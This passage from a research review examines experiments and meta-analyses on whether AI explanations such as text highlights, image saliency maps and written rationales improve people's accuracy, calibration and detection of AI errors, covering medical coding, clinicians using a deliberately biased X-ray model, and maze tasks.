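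The size of the time savings is also uncertain. The share of records that coders completed with AI rose from 37% in October to 80% in November and 91% in December. If the workload was steady, about two thirds of the records coded by hand came from October, so anything else that made coders faster during the autumn would look like a benefit of AI. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that changes over time may have affected the results. They say accuracy was maintained, but the trial's research questions were about time and satisfaction.

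### Long and short notes

The Easy-ICD trial seems to support the idea that help is more useful on longer documents. Each of the 15 participants coded ten long notes, averaging 307 words, and then ten short ones, averaging 166. The tool suggested five to seven codes for each note. Nine people coded the long notes by hand and the short ones with the tool, and the other six did the reverse.

| Median seconds per note | By hand | With Easy-ICD |
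|---|---|---|
| Long notes | 270 (nine people) | 121.5 (six people) |
| Short notes | 101.5 (six people) | 119 (nine people) |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the tool typically saves 123 seconds on a long note, or 46% of the 270 seconds needed by hand. On short notes, people were slightly slower with the tool, though the difference was not significant. They conclude that such tools are most useful for longer notes.

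But the six people who used the tool on long notes also coded the short notes by hand, and they were faster both times, so they may have been faster coders regardless of the tool. The notes were in Swedish, and five of these six were Swedish, compared with three of the nine in the other group, which was mostly Norwegian.

A difference between the groups could explain the whole pattern. Suppose that the tool reduces time by the same proportion on every note, to a fraction *t* of the time by hand, and that the group of six needs a fraction *g* of the other group's time. Then:

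long notes: *t* × *g* = 121.5 / 270 = 0.45

short notes: *t* / *g* = 119 / 101.5 = 1.17

Solving these gives *t* = 0.73 and *g* = 0.62. So the results would also fit a tool that saves 27% on notes of any length, if one group is 38% faster than the other. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the tool helps with all notes or only with long ones. Testing that would require each person to code some notes of each length with the tool and some without it.

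Easy-ICD's time saving of 27% to 46% is similar in size to the savings from attention highlights in the legal trials. But Easy-ICD seems to have achieved it with suggested codes alone, so faster work with a coding tool is not evidence that its heatmap helped.

The coding trials also don't show how often coders accepted the AI's mistakes. Gao and colleagues measured how well coders corrected errors in the diagnoses listed in the record, and found that coders with the full tool restored missing codes about three times as well as those working by hand. But the AI's suggestions could help correct those errors, so the result doesn't show whether coders would notice when the suggestions themselves were wrong.

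### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a heatmap helps clinicians avoid being misled by a model that is wrong. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause.

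The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see heatmaps as well, so the experiment has a prediction-only baseline.

The heatmaps coloured the parts of the X-ray that the model had used most. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it as a pneumonia model. It relied on signs of age such as low bone density, so its heatmap coloured bones instead of lungs.

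| | Accuracy | Change from no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good. Without heatmaps, a hospital would need about four diagnoses made with the standard model to offset the harm from one made with the biased model.

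Heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model, and the difference was not significant. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps could have slightly increased the harm or prevented over half of it. Even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model could also easily be chance. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment on medical images, in which adding a saliency map to an AI prediction also gave neurosurgeons no significant further gain.

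This result is discouraging because the errors should have been relatively easy to spot. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, and the heatmap coloured bones, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician may not realise that colour on the ribs means the model used the ribs to predict pneumonia. A clinician who does realise this may still dismiss the colour as a quirk of the software and accept the prediction, much as a participant in Schuff and colleagues' study dismissed a red full stop.

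The study's findings may not fully apply to text. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows which area influenced the model's prediction but not which feature, and bone density is hard to recognise from a patch. In a written record, a heatmap for a model with the same bias might highlight "82-year-old", which anyone can read. But a reader might well accept age as a sensible reason, since pneumonia is more common in older people, and the highlight would then make the biased prediction more convincing.

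The clinicians also judged written cases in a survey, where they had no patient to examine and saw only three predictions from biased models. At work, they might learn over several months that a tool overdiagnoses pneumonia in old people, but only if they found out the correct diagnoses. A hospital would have to accept the mistakes made in the meantime.

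## Confidence and trust compared with performance

Heatmaps did little to stop clinicians from following a biased model. They could also do less visible harm by making reviewers more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions. A confident reviewer has less reason to reread the document or ask a colleague.

Questionnaires measure several attitudes that are easy to mix up. Confidence is how likely people think their own decision is to be right. Trust is their opinion of the tool, and rated helpfulness is their opinion of the highlights. Any of these can differ from performance. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' matching experiment liked highlights that made them less accurate. The Thomson Reuters editors' trust in attention highlights and the medical experts' low ratings in the study by Carvallo and colleagues are similarly weak evidence of how well people worked.

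### Measuring overconfidence

If people state their confidence as a percentage, researchers can compare it directly with how often they are right:

overconfidence = mean stated confidence − accuracy

Suppose reviewers without highlights are 70% confident on average and get 70% of their decisions right, so their overconfidence is zero. With highlights, their mean confidence rises to 80% while their accuracy stays at 70%, so they are overconfident by 10 points. The extra confidence would have been justified if their accuracy had also risen to 80%.

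Average confidence can hide whether reviewers are more confident when they are right. If two reviewers each get 70 of 100 decisions right, one might state 70% confidence for every decision. The other might state 85% for the 70 right decisions and 35% for the 30 wrong ones, which also averages 70%. Both have zero overconfidence on average, but only the second reviewer's confidence would help a supervisor choose which decisions to check.

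Most experiments ask people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 instead of giving a percentage. A rating of 3.8 is not on the same scale as an accuracy of 49%, so these experiments can only show whether confidence and accuracy change together.

### Experiments that measured both

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap of the image or a written rationale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from 2025.

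| | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation raised people's confidence by 0.20 on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant increase, without making them more accurate. Seeing the AI's answer did improve their accuracy, but it did not raise their confidence. These results combine heatmaps with written rationales, so they don't show the effect of heatmaps alone.

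Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer. The odds of switching fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence. If a person with a confidence of 3 switched half the time, a person with a confidence of 4 would switch about 37% of the time. Participants had this confidence before they received any help, and confidence gained from an explanation may not have the same effect.

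Two other experiments had similar results. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles alone and then again with an AI's labels and explanations. Their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, but their agreement with the reference labels rose only from 47% to about 50%. Confidence was higher with the AI's help whether or not the AI's label matched the reference. In the study by Qu and colleagues, confidence also rose without a significant gain in accuracy. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the explanations or highlights.

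But explanations don't always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared separate groups totaling about 200 people. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty. People without explanations were almost as confident when the AI's advice was wrong (5.70) as when it was right (5.86).

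*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) also found no significant change in confidence, or in how often people accepted the AI's advice. But eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. An explanation may therefore reduce checking even when people don't feel more confident. The test of confidence was weak because three participants missed the explanations entirely.

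The way researchers measure confidence may account for some of the disagreement. In the puzzle and news experiments, people rated their confidence about the same item before and after the explanation, and people may become surer just by thinking about an item for longer. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) also used before-and-after ratings, but confidence rose only with some kinds of explanation, so thinking for longer can't fully explain the increase.

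In the puzzle experiment, confidence did not rise when people reconsidered after seeing the AI's answer, which also seems to count against this account. But if the AI was right 76% of the time, as the researchers told participants, it disagreed with at least 39% of their first answers. Those disagreements may have lowered confidence enough to offset a rise where the AI agreed. Adding a group that looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation would show whether this account is correct.

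### Highlights made by people and by machines

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested whether people would do better with explanations made by other people. They used questions about passages of 125 to 175 words. The human explanations came from 40 people, who answered such questions and either marked the words that supported their answer or explained it in writing. The researchers produced the machine highlights from BERT with integrated gradients and conservative LRP, which traces the model's output back through its layers to the input words. The written machine explanations came from ChatGPT.

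A new group of 136 people then judged whether each of eight answers was right. Four were, and each explanation supported its answer whether or not that answer was right. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. They used one set of questions to test highlights and another to test written explanations.

| Question set | What participants saw with the answer | Judged correctly |
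|---|---|---|
| Highlights | Nothing | 79.2% |
| Highlights | Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| Highlights | Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Highlights | Words marked by people | 71.9% |
| Highlights | Only the answer marked | 71.7% |
| Written | Nothing | 72.5% |
| Written | Explanation by a person | 76.7% |
| Written | Explanation by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Written | Sentence copied or paraphrased from the passage | 67.5% |

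None of the differences within either set was significant. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed fairly large effects, and Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that it was too small to detect or rule out the small effects found in earlier research. Whether the answer was right mattered much more than the type of explanation. Overall, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

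People rated human highlights an average of 1.2 points out of 5 more helpful than integrated gradients. Integrated gradients had the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw them were the most accurate. They also took longer than people who saw human highlights. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the unconvincing highlights made participants check the answers more carefully. But people who saw no highlights did about as well, and the gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

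Participants' trust in the AI correlated negatively with their accuracy (−0.38), as did their ratings of helpfulness (−0.26). Pafla and colleagues take this as a sign that people who trusted the AI checked its answers less. But participants rated their trust at the end, so spotting more errors could also have lowered their trust. The result also depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If the AI were nearly always right, trust could correlate with better performance.

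High ratings can also accompany good performance. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people law-school reasoning questions with help from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that it got 60% right. People who saw its written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers. They also corrected more of its errors (47.5% compared with 27.5%) and gave its explanations the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. These explanations were written arguments, which a reader can check step by step, so the result is weak evidence about heatmaps that shade words.

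### Explanation confirmation bias

In the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, one question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The model's answer was "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", but the correct answer was "Khagan". The highlighted words included "posthumously declared". A reader looking for a title given after death would expect those words to be highlighted, and so might accept the wrong answer.

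Pafla and colleagues call this explanation confirmation bias. People already have an idea of which words should matter, and judge a highlight by whether it matches. While testing the heatmaps, the researchers noticed that they too thought a heatmap was good if it marked the words they would have marked, and felt disappointed if it didn't.

Their evidence for the bias is indirect. Participants rated human highlights above integrated gradients for right answers but not for wrong ones, which suggests that people largely agree on which words should support a right answer. But the researchers did not ask participants which words they expected to see. Liking a highlight on a relevant passage is reasonable if it saves time. The preference becomes a harmful bias when a highlight that matches people's expectations leads them to accept a wrong answer. Testing for that would require highlights that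 matched or contradicted each person's expectations.

Pafla and colleagues advise designers not to call saliency maps explanations. Machine highlights seemed less helpful to people than human ones, and even human highlights did no better than showing no highlights. Calling highlights explanations also encourages readers to treat a familiar-looking highlight as a reason to believe the answer. The researchers suggest offering highlights as a way to explore a text instead, especially one longer than the passages in their experiment. The experiment did not test whether a different name would change what people do.

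### Explanations with nothing in them

If explanations mainly reassure people, an empty one might work as well as a real one. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% if told only "because I have to make copies".

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust, using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw real explanations of the calculations, and one saw empty explanations, such as a statement that the app needed her details because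 "they are necessary for the algorithm".

| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The difference in trust is striking even with such small groups, but the difference in choices could still be due to chance. The supposedly empty explanations also had a little content. One told users they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in that group who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise. The salad wasn't clearly a mistake either, since the mother would accept some sacrifice to lose weight.

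In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, even randomly highlighted words made people follow the model more often. This experiment is a better test for heatmaps because it had larger groups and used highlighted text. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include an empty explanation as a comparison, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence.

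### Highlights that make no sense

Bad explanations can also lower trust. This would help reviewers if it happened mainly when the model was wrong.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier. The labels were right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Some students saw no marks on the pictures, some saw marks on features that help identify the animal, such as ears and whiskers, and others saw marks mostly on the background or patches of fur. Afterwards, the students estimated the classifier's accuracy.

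Students who saw the senseless marks gave significantly lower estimates than those who saw no marks, and the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the classifier's real accuracy. Sensible marks did not raise estimates. The marks therefore changed the students' opinion of the classifier but gave them no information about how often it had been right. The students had some reason to be suspicious, since a real classifier that relied on the background might well fail on new pictures. But the senseless marks appeared with both right and wrong labels, so nobody could use them to pick out the errors.

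*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations reduced reported trust in the classifier that most deserved it, which was 97% accurate, but made no difference for one that was 3% accurate. For a classifier that was 76% accurate, people's behaviour showed the most trust with faithful explanations and the most mistrust with random ones.

In the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, people accepted almost half of the wrong answers, even though they rated the explanations of wrong answers as less helpful and lower in quality. They gave these ratings after judging each answer, so they may have rated an explanation lower because they had already found the error.

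Sensible explanations don't always raise trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that every format it tested raised trust in an optimisation tool, but in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations of a software agent's choices lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Neither experiment used word highlights.

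### Data scientists who missed planted errors

Knowing how models work might protect people from misreading these displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a technology company examining a model that predicted income from census data. Five used SHAP plots, and six used plots of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate score for each input, so a chart can show exactly what each input contributes.

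The researchers planted or asked about six common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the plots. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any expression of doubt. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

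Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw the real plots, and others saw plots with the names of the inputs rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and just as willing to call the model ready for use.

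In this survey, people who felt surer that they understood the plots read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. More experienced participants also read them better and had less confidence in the model. However, reading a plot correctly is easier than noticing that the data behind it are wrong, and fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores in the plots for single predictions meant.

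Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust these tools. Neither part of the study had a group without plots, so it can't show that the plots raised confidence or caused people to miss errors. The study also used tables of numbers and categories rather than text, but a reviewer with no training in machine learning is unlikely to find SHAP scores easier to interpret as shaded words.

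### Why highlights might make people surer

A reviewer may take shading as a sign that the software has read the whole document. The Thomson Reuters editor who thought any mention of injuries would have been shaded pale blue gave this reason. But this belief can't explain the rise in confidence on the visual puzzles, which had no long document to read. It may add to confidence on long texts, where reviewers can't easily check everything, but no experiment here varied text length while measuring confidence.

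Highlights might also make the task feel easier. The survey by Kaur and colleagues partly fits this idea, because people using the additive model's plots reported less mental effort and more confidence in their understanding than people using SHAP. They also read the plots more accurately, so their extra confidence may have been justified. The idea fits less well with the study by Qu and colleagues, where participants became more confident although they took longer over each abstract, and with the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, where the type of highlight made no significant difference to mental effort.

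The idea that highlights confirm a first impression has more support. Most participants in the study by Qu and colleagues used highlights to double-check their decisions. Pafla and colleagues also cite earlier research in which explanations that supported people's own judgement gave them confidence, whether or not that judgement was right.

If this account is correct, confidence should rise most when the highlights support a person's first answer, and rise less or fall when they contradict it. The averages from the puzzle and news experiments can't show whether this happens because they combine both cases. Researchers could test it by recording each person's answer and confidence before showing the highlights, then reporting the change in confidence separately for each case. The result would matter most for people whose first answer was wrong but supported by the highlights, since any added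 confidence would make the error harder to catch.

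## Systematic reviews and meta-analyses

Many of the experiments described so far had too few participants to detect a modest benefit or harm. Combining dozens of experiments reduces this problem. A systematic review collects the studies that meet stated criteria, and a meta-analysis also averages their results. The meta-analyses published since 2022 have broadly found that people do better with an AI's prediction and an explanation than with no AI, but little or no better than with the prediction alone. None covers text heatmaps alone.

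### Saliency maps on images

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, which are heatmaps laid over images. Müller searched four databases in February 2024, followed up references, and kept studies that used a real neural network and measured people's performance, such as accuracy or speed. The review excluded studies of text, tables and video. At least 62% of the 68 studies used lay participants, and only six used experts in the subject of the images.

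Of the 68 studies Müller reviewed, 47 compared saliency maps with a baseline without them. Maps helped in 26 of these 47 studies, made no difference in 33 and did harm in 14. The counts add up to more than 47 because the same maps could help in one condition and make no difference in another. They are a poor measure of how likely a map is to help, since a study that tests six displays has six chances to find a benefit. Müller also set no minimum standard of quality, and only about half of all the studies reviewed reported any statistical analysis.

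The participants' task mattered more than anything else.

| Task | Effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Detecting that a model relies on a misleading clue | The most consistent benefits |
| Learning to tell similar categories apart, with maps as feedback | Benefits in both studies |
| Predicting the AI's answer, or whether it is right | Mixed |
| Understanding why a model confuses similar categories | No benefit |
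| Classifying everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classifying difficult images, including medical ones | Usually no benefit |

Maps were therefore more useful for judging a model than for judging an image. A document reviewer's job is closer to judging an image, because the reviewer decides individual cases. When people judged images, maps usually helped only if the AI was right. In a medical study by Sayres and colleagues, maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present, but led them to diagnose it in normal images. Müller also cites five publications in which maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate.

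Map design had less effect than one might expect. Even badly distorted maps usually did not reduce accuracy, probably because many tasks did not depend on knowing where to look. In one study of bone fractures, radiologists with more expertise did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Those with less expertise did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present.

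In all six studies that tried it, adding information about what the model had detected in the coloured area, such as similar pictures, worked better than a heatmap alone. Researchers often design such studies to show the benefits of a new method, so the comparison may favour the additions.

### How a meta-analysis combines results

Experiments measure performance in different units, so a meta-analysis first converts each result to a common scale. A usual choice is Hedges' *g*:

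*g* = *c* × (average score with help − average score without help) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person, and *c* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If reviewers get 75% of documents right with highlights and 70% without, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then *g* is about 0.5. The average reviewer with highlights then does better than about 69% of reviewers without them. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

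A five-point gain would give a *g* of about 1.0 among reviewers whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, but a smaller *g* among reviewers whose scores vary more. A larger *g* therefore doesn't always mean that reviewers judged more documents correctly.

The meta-analysis then averages the values of *g*, giving more weight to more precise results. The 95% interval around the average shows how uncertain the average is, not how much the effect varies from one tool to another.

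### What explanations add to a prediction

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pooled results from nine articles. According to Müller, they found a benefit from AI with explanations compared with no AI, but none compared with AI predictions alone. Only the second comparison separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions.

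Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated both comparisons with 27 articles. People performed better with AI explanations than with no AI (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than with AI predictions alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning weaknesses that could distort their results, tended to report larger gains, so even the small average gain may be an overestimate. Performance did not differ significantly between types of explanation, which included scores for individual inputs, similar examples and descriptions of what would change the prediction.

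A broader meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average *g* with its 95% interval.

| | AI without explanations | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|
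| Person and AI, compared with the person alone | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| Person and AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |

AI help improved people's performance by about the same amount with or without explanations. Subtracting the averages in the top row gives −0.03. If the two groups of results were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would be roughly −0.20 to 0.14. For reviewers whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 1.4. A large average benefit from explanations is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either.

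The bottom row shows that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, so they did not achieve complementary performance. The result depended heavily on which was better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

These estimates mostly come from comparing different experiments, and the experiments with explanations may have used harder tasks or weaker models. Haag, and Schemmer and colleagues, addressed the question more directly by comparing explanations with AI predictions alone, and found effects in the same direction.

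A newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, seems to conflict with earlier findings. It pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the gain is measured against people working alone. The comparison between experiments with and without explanations is also exploratory, because the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as having a more accurate AI.

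The explanations studied by Vaccaro and colleagues may have been written, and written explanations can add facts and reasoning that a heatmap can't. The finding is a reason to test written explanations against predictions alone, but it provides little evidence about heatmaps. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. They checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and call for larger independent audits.

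### What the averages hide

An average effect can hide opposite effects on right and wrong AI outputs. Suppose highlights raise reviewers' accuracy by 4 points on documents the AI got right and lower it by 12 points on documents it got wrong. The overall effect depends on how often the AI was right in the experiment.

| Share of documents the AI got right | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | +4 points |
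| 75% | 0 |
| 50% | −4 points |

A meta-analysis that gave these three experiments equal weight would report no effect, although the highlights worked the same way in each. An experiment in which the AI is always right can't reveal the harm. The trial with law students had a similar limitation, because the researchers chose only complaints the model had summarised well.

The choice of baseline can also make explanations look useful. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI predictions tended to help people, but explanations added no specific benefit, so they would have looked useful only in comparison with the group without AI. In the studies Müller reviewed, some apparent successes in image classification came from comparing people who had heatmaps against random guessing.

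Pooled analyses also combine lay people with experts. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found almost the same gain from AI help for crowd workers (0.62) as for other participants (0.66). In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers tended to gain less. Neither result shows whether experts gain more from explanations.

Results vary so much between experiments that any average is a weak guide to how a new tool will perform. In the 2024 data, the average gain over people alone was 0.64. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the reported variation implies that about 95% of them lie between −0.6 and 1.9, so in some cases people did considerably worse with AI than alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals were more likely to publish experiments in which AI help improved people's performance, which would inflate the average.

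The 2024 analysis includes the beer- and book-review experiments by Bansal and colleagues and the follow-up to the hotel-review study, so its agreement with those experiments is partly the same evidence counted twice.

These meta-analyses pool task performance, not trust or reliance, so their averages can't show whether explanations make people accept more wrong outputs. The five publications on agreement that Müller cites are relevant, but they concern images and give no pooled estimate. An average for reliance would also have to separate correct AI outputs from wrong ones.

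### How far image results apply to text

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance more on tasks with images (*g* = 0.84, interval 0.64 to 1.03) than on tasks with text (0.41, interval 0.22 to 0.60). These figures cover all kinds of AI help, so they don't show that image heatmaps work better than text heatmaps.

The tasks may also explain part of the gap. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that the analysis includes, the AI was right 73% of the time on both hotel reviews and pictures of birds. People working alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. People and AI together scored 69% on the reviews, less than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, more than either alone. Because people were better at the bird task, they may also have been better at recognising the AI's mistakes on it.

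A coloured patch on an image, as in the X-ray experiment, doesn't show what the model detected there. A shaded word such as "placebo" already has a meaning for the reader, so text heatmaps may need less of the extra information that improved image maps. They still need some, because a word can have more than one meaning. If a model shades "discharge" in a medical record, the reader can't tell whether the model treated it as a symptom or as the patient leaving hospital.

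Heatmaps suit text less well than images because people read text in sequence. A doctor who looks at a coloured patch on an X-ray can still see the rest of the image and quickly compare the patch with its surroundings. A reader who jumps to a shaded sentence on page 12 has not seen the first 11 pages, and may miss an earlier definition that changes the sentence's meaning. Findings about what people miss outside the coloured area of an image could therefore underestimate the problem in long documents.

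The same difference may explain why results on speed vary. Müller cites several studies in which saliency maps slowed people down or overloaded them. An image is quick to inspect, so the map just adds something to interpret. In a long document, shading can save much more reading time than it takes to interpret, as it probably did for the law students. Participants in the study by Qu and colleagues took longer with highlights and a confidence value, but they were reading short abstracts, where there was less reading to save.

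Highlights seem to help more when the answer lies in one place, for both images and text. In an experiment that Müller describes, people found it easier to classify a picture from its highlighted parts when the category depended on a single object than when it depended on the whole scene or on how objects were arranged. In text, highlights helped people find the one detail that distinguished two news articles, but did not help them weigh the praise in a book review against its criticism.

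## Highlights that mark evidence or uncertainty

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation of an AI's answer improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people check whether the answer is right. The paper offers this as a reason why explanations help with some tasks and not others. On this view, designers should choose highlights that reduce the time and effort needed to check the answer, whether or not those highlights show how the model works.

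### Whether the highlight settles the answer

Fok and Weld compare two highlights that look alike. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can check the answer by reading only that sentence. In the other, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reader has to read the rest of the review to check the label, as with the book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

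They conclude that verifiability matters more than faithfulness when someone has to make a single decision. An AI might answer "Ulm" from memory and only then look for a sentence that confirms it. Highlighting that sentence would not show how the AI got its answer, but it would let the reader check the answer.

If people can check answers reliably, even a poor AI can help them. Fok and Weld imagine a person who gets 80% of answers right alone and an AI that gets 10% right. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, accepts those answers and works out the rest unaided, their expected accuracy is:

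0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 96%. The calculation assumes that people do as well as usual on the questions the AI gets wrong, which is optimistic if those questions are harder for everyone.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not let people check the AI's answer, and people with AI help failed to beat both the AI alone and people alone. In three, people with AI help beat both, but they also did so without explanations. In the other five, the explanation let people check the answer, and people with AI help beat both. The pattern has no exceptions, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed checking after the results were published, so the sorting illustrates their argument more than it tests it.

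How much evidence is enough depends on the question. In a maze, one highlighted route can show that an exit is reachable. To show that it is the nearest of three exits, the AI would have to highlight the shortest route to each. Kim and colleagues' sentence-matching highlights similarly covered all three candidate articles.

### Mazes with highlighted routes

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are a more direct test because they varied both the difficulty of the task and the effort of checking the explanation. Participants had to find which of four exits they could reach from the start. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Its explanation was a highlighted route to the exit it recommended, and whenever the exit was wrong, the route went through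 a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, some saw only the AI's answer and others also saw the highlighted route. Among those who saw only the answer, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. The routes reduced overreliance only on hard mazes, where people who saw them also found the right exit more often. The researchers had expected the routes to reduce overreliance on medium mazes too.

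The second experiment added 170 people who saw the route written out as a list of steps ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace on the maze themselves. On both medium and hard mazes, people accepted more wrong answers with written routes than with highlighted ones, even though both contained the same information. Written routes were no better than showing the AI's answer alone.

A small exploratory experiment tested highlights that made the AI's mistakes even more obvious. In one version, the highlighted route stopped at the wall the AI had crossed. In another, the route turned blue beyond the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The result shows that people readily reject an answer when they can see it is wrong, but each person saw only about three wrong answers, so it doesn't show that blue routes always work.

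Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The smaller payment rose or fell after each choice, until the participant was close to accepting either option. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one. That was worth just under two cents, but it shows that people preferred the explanation that was easier to check.

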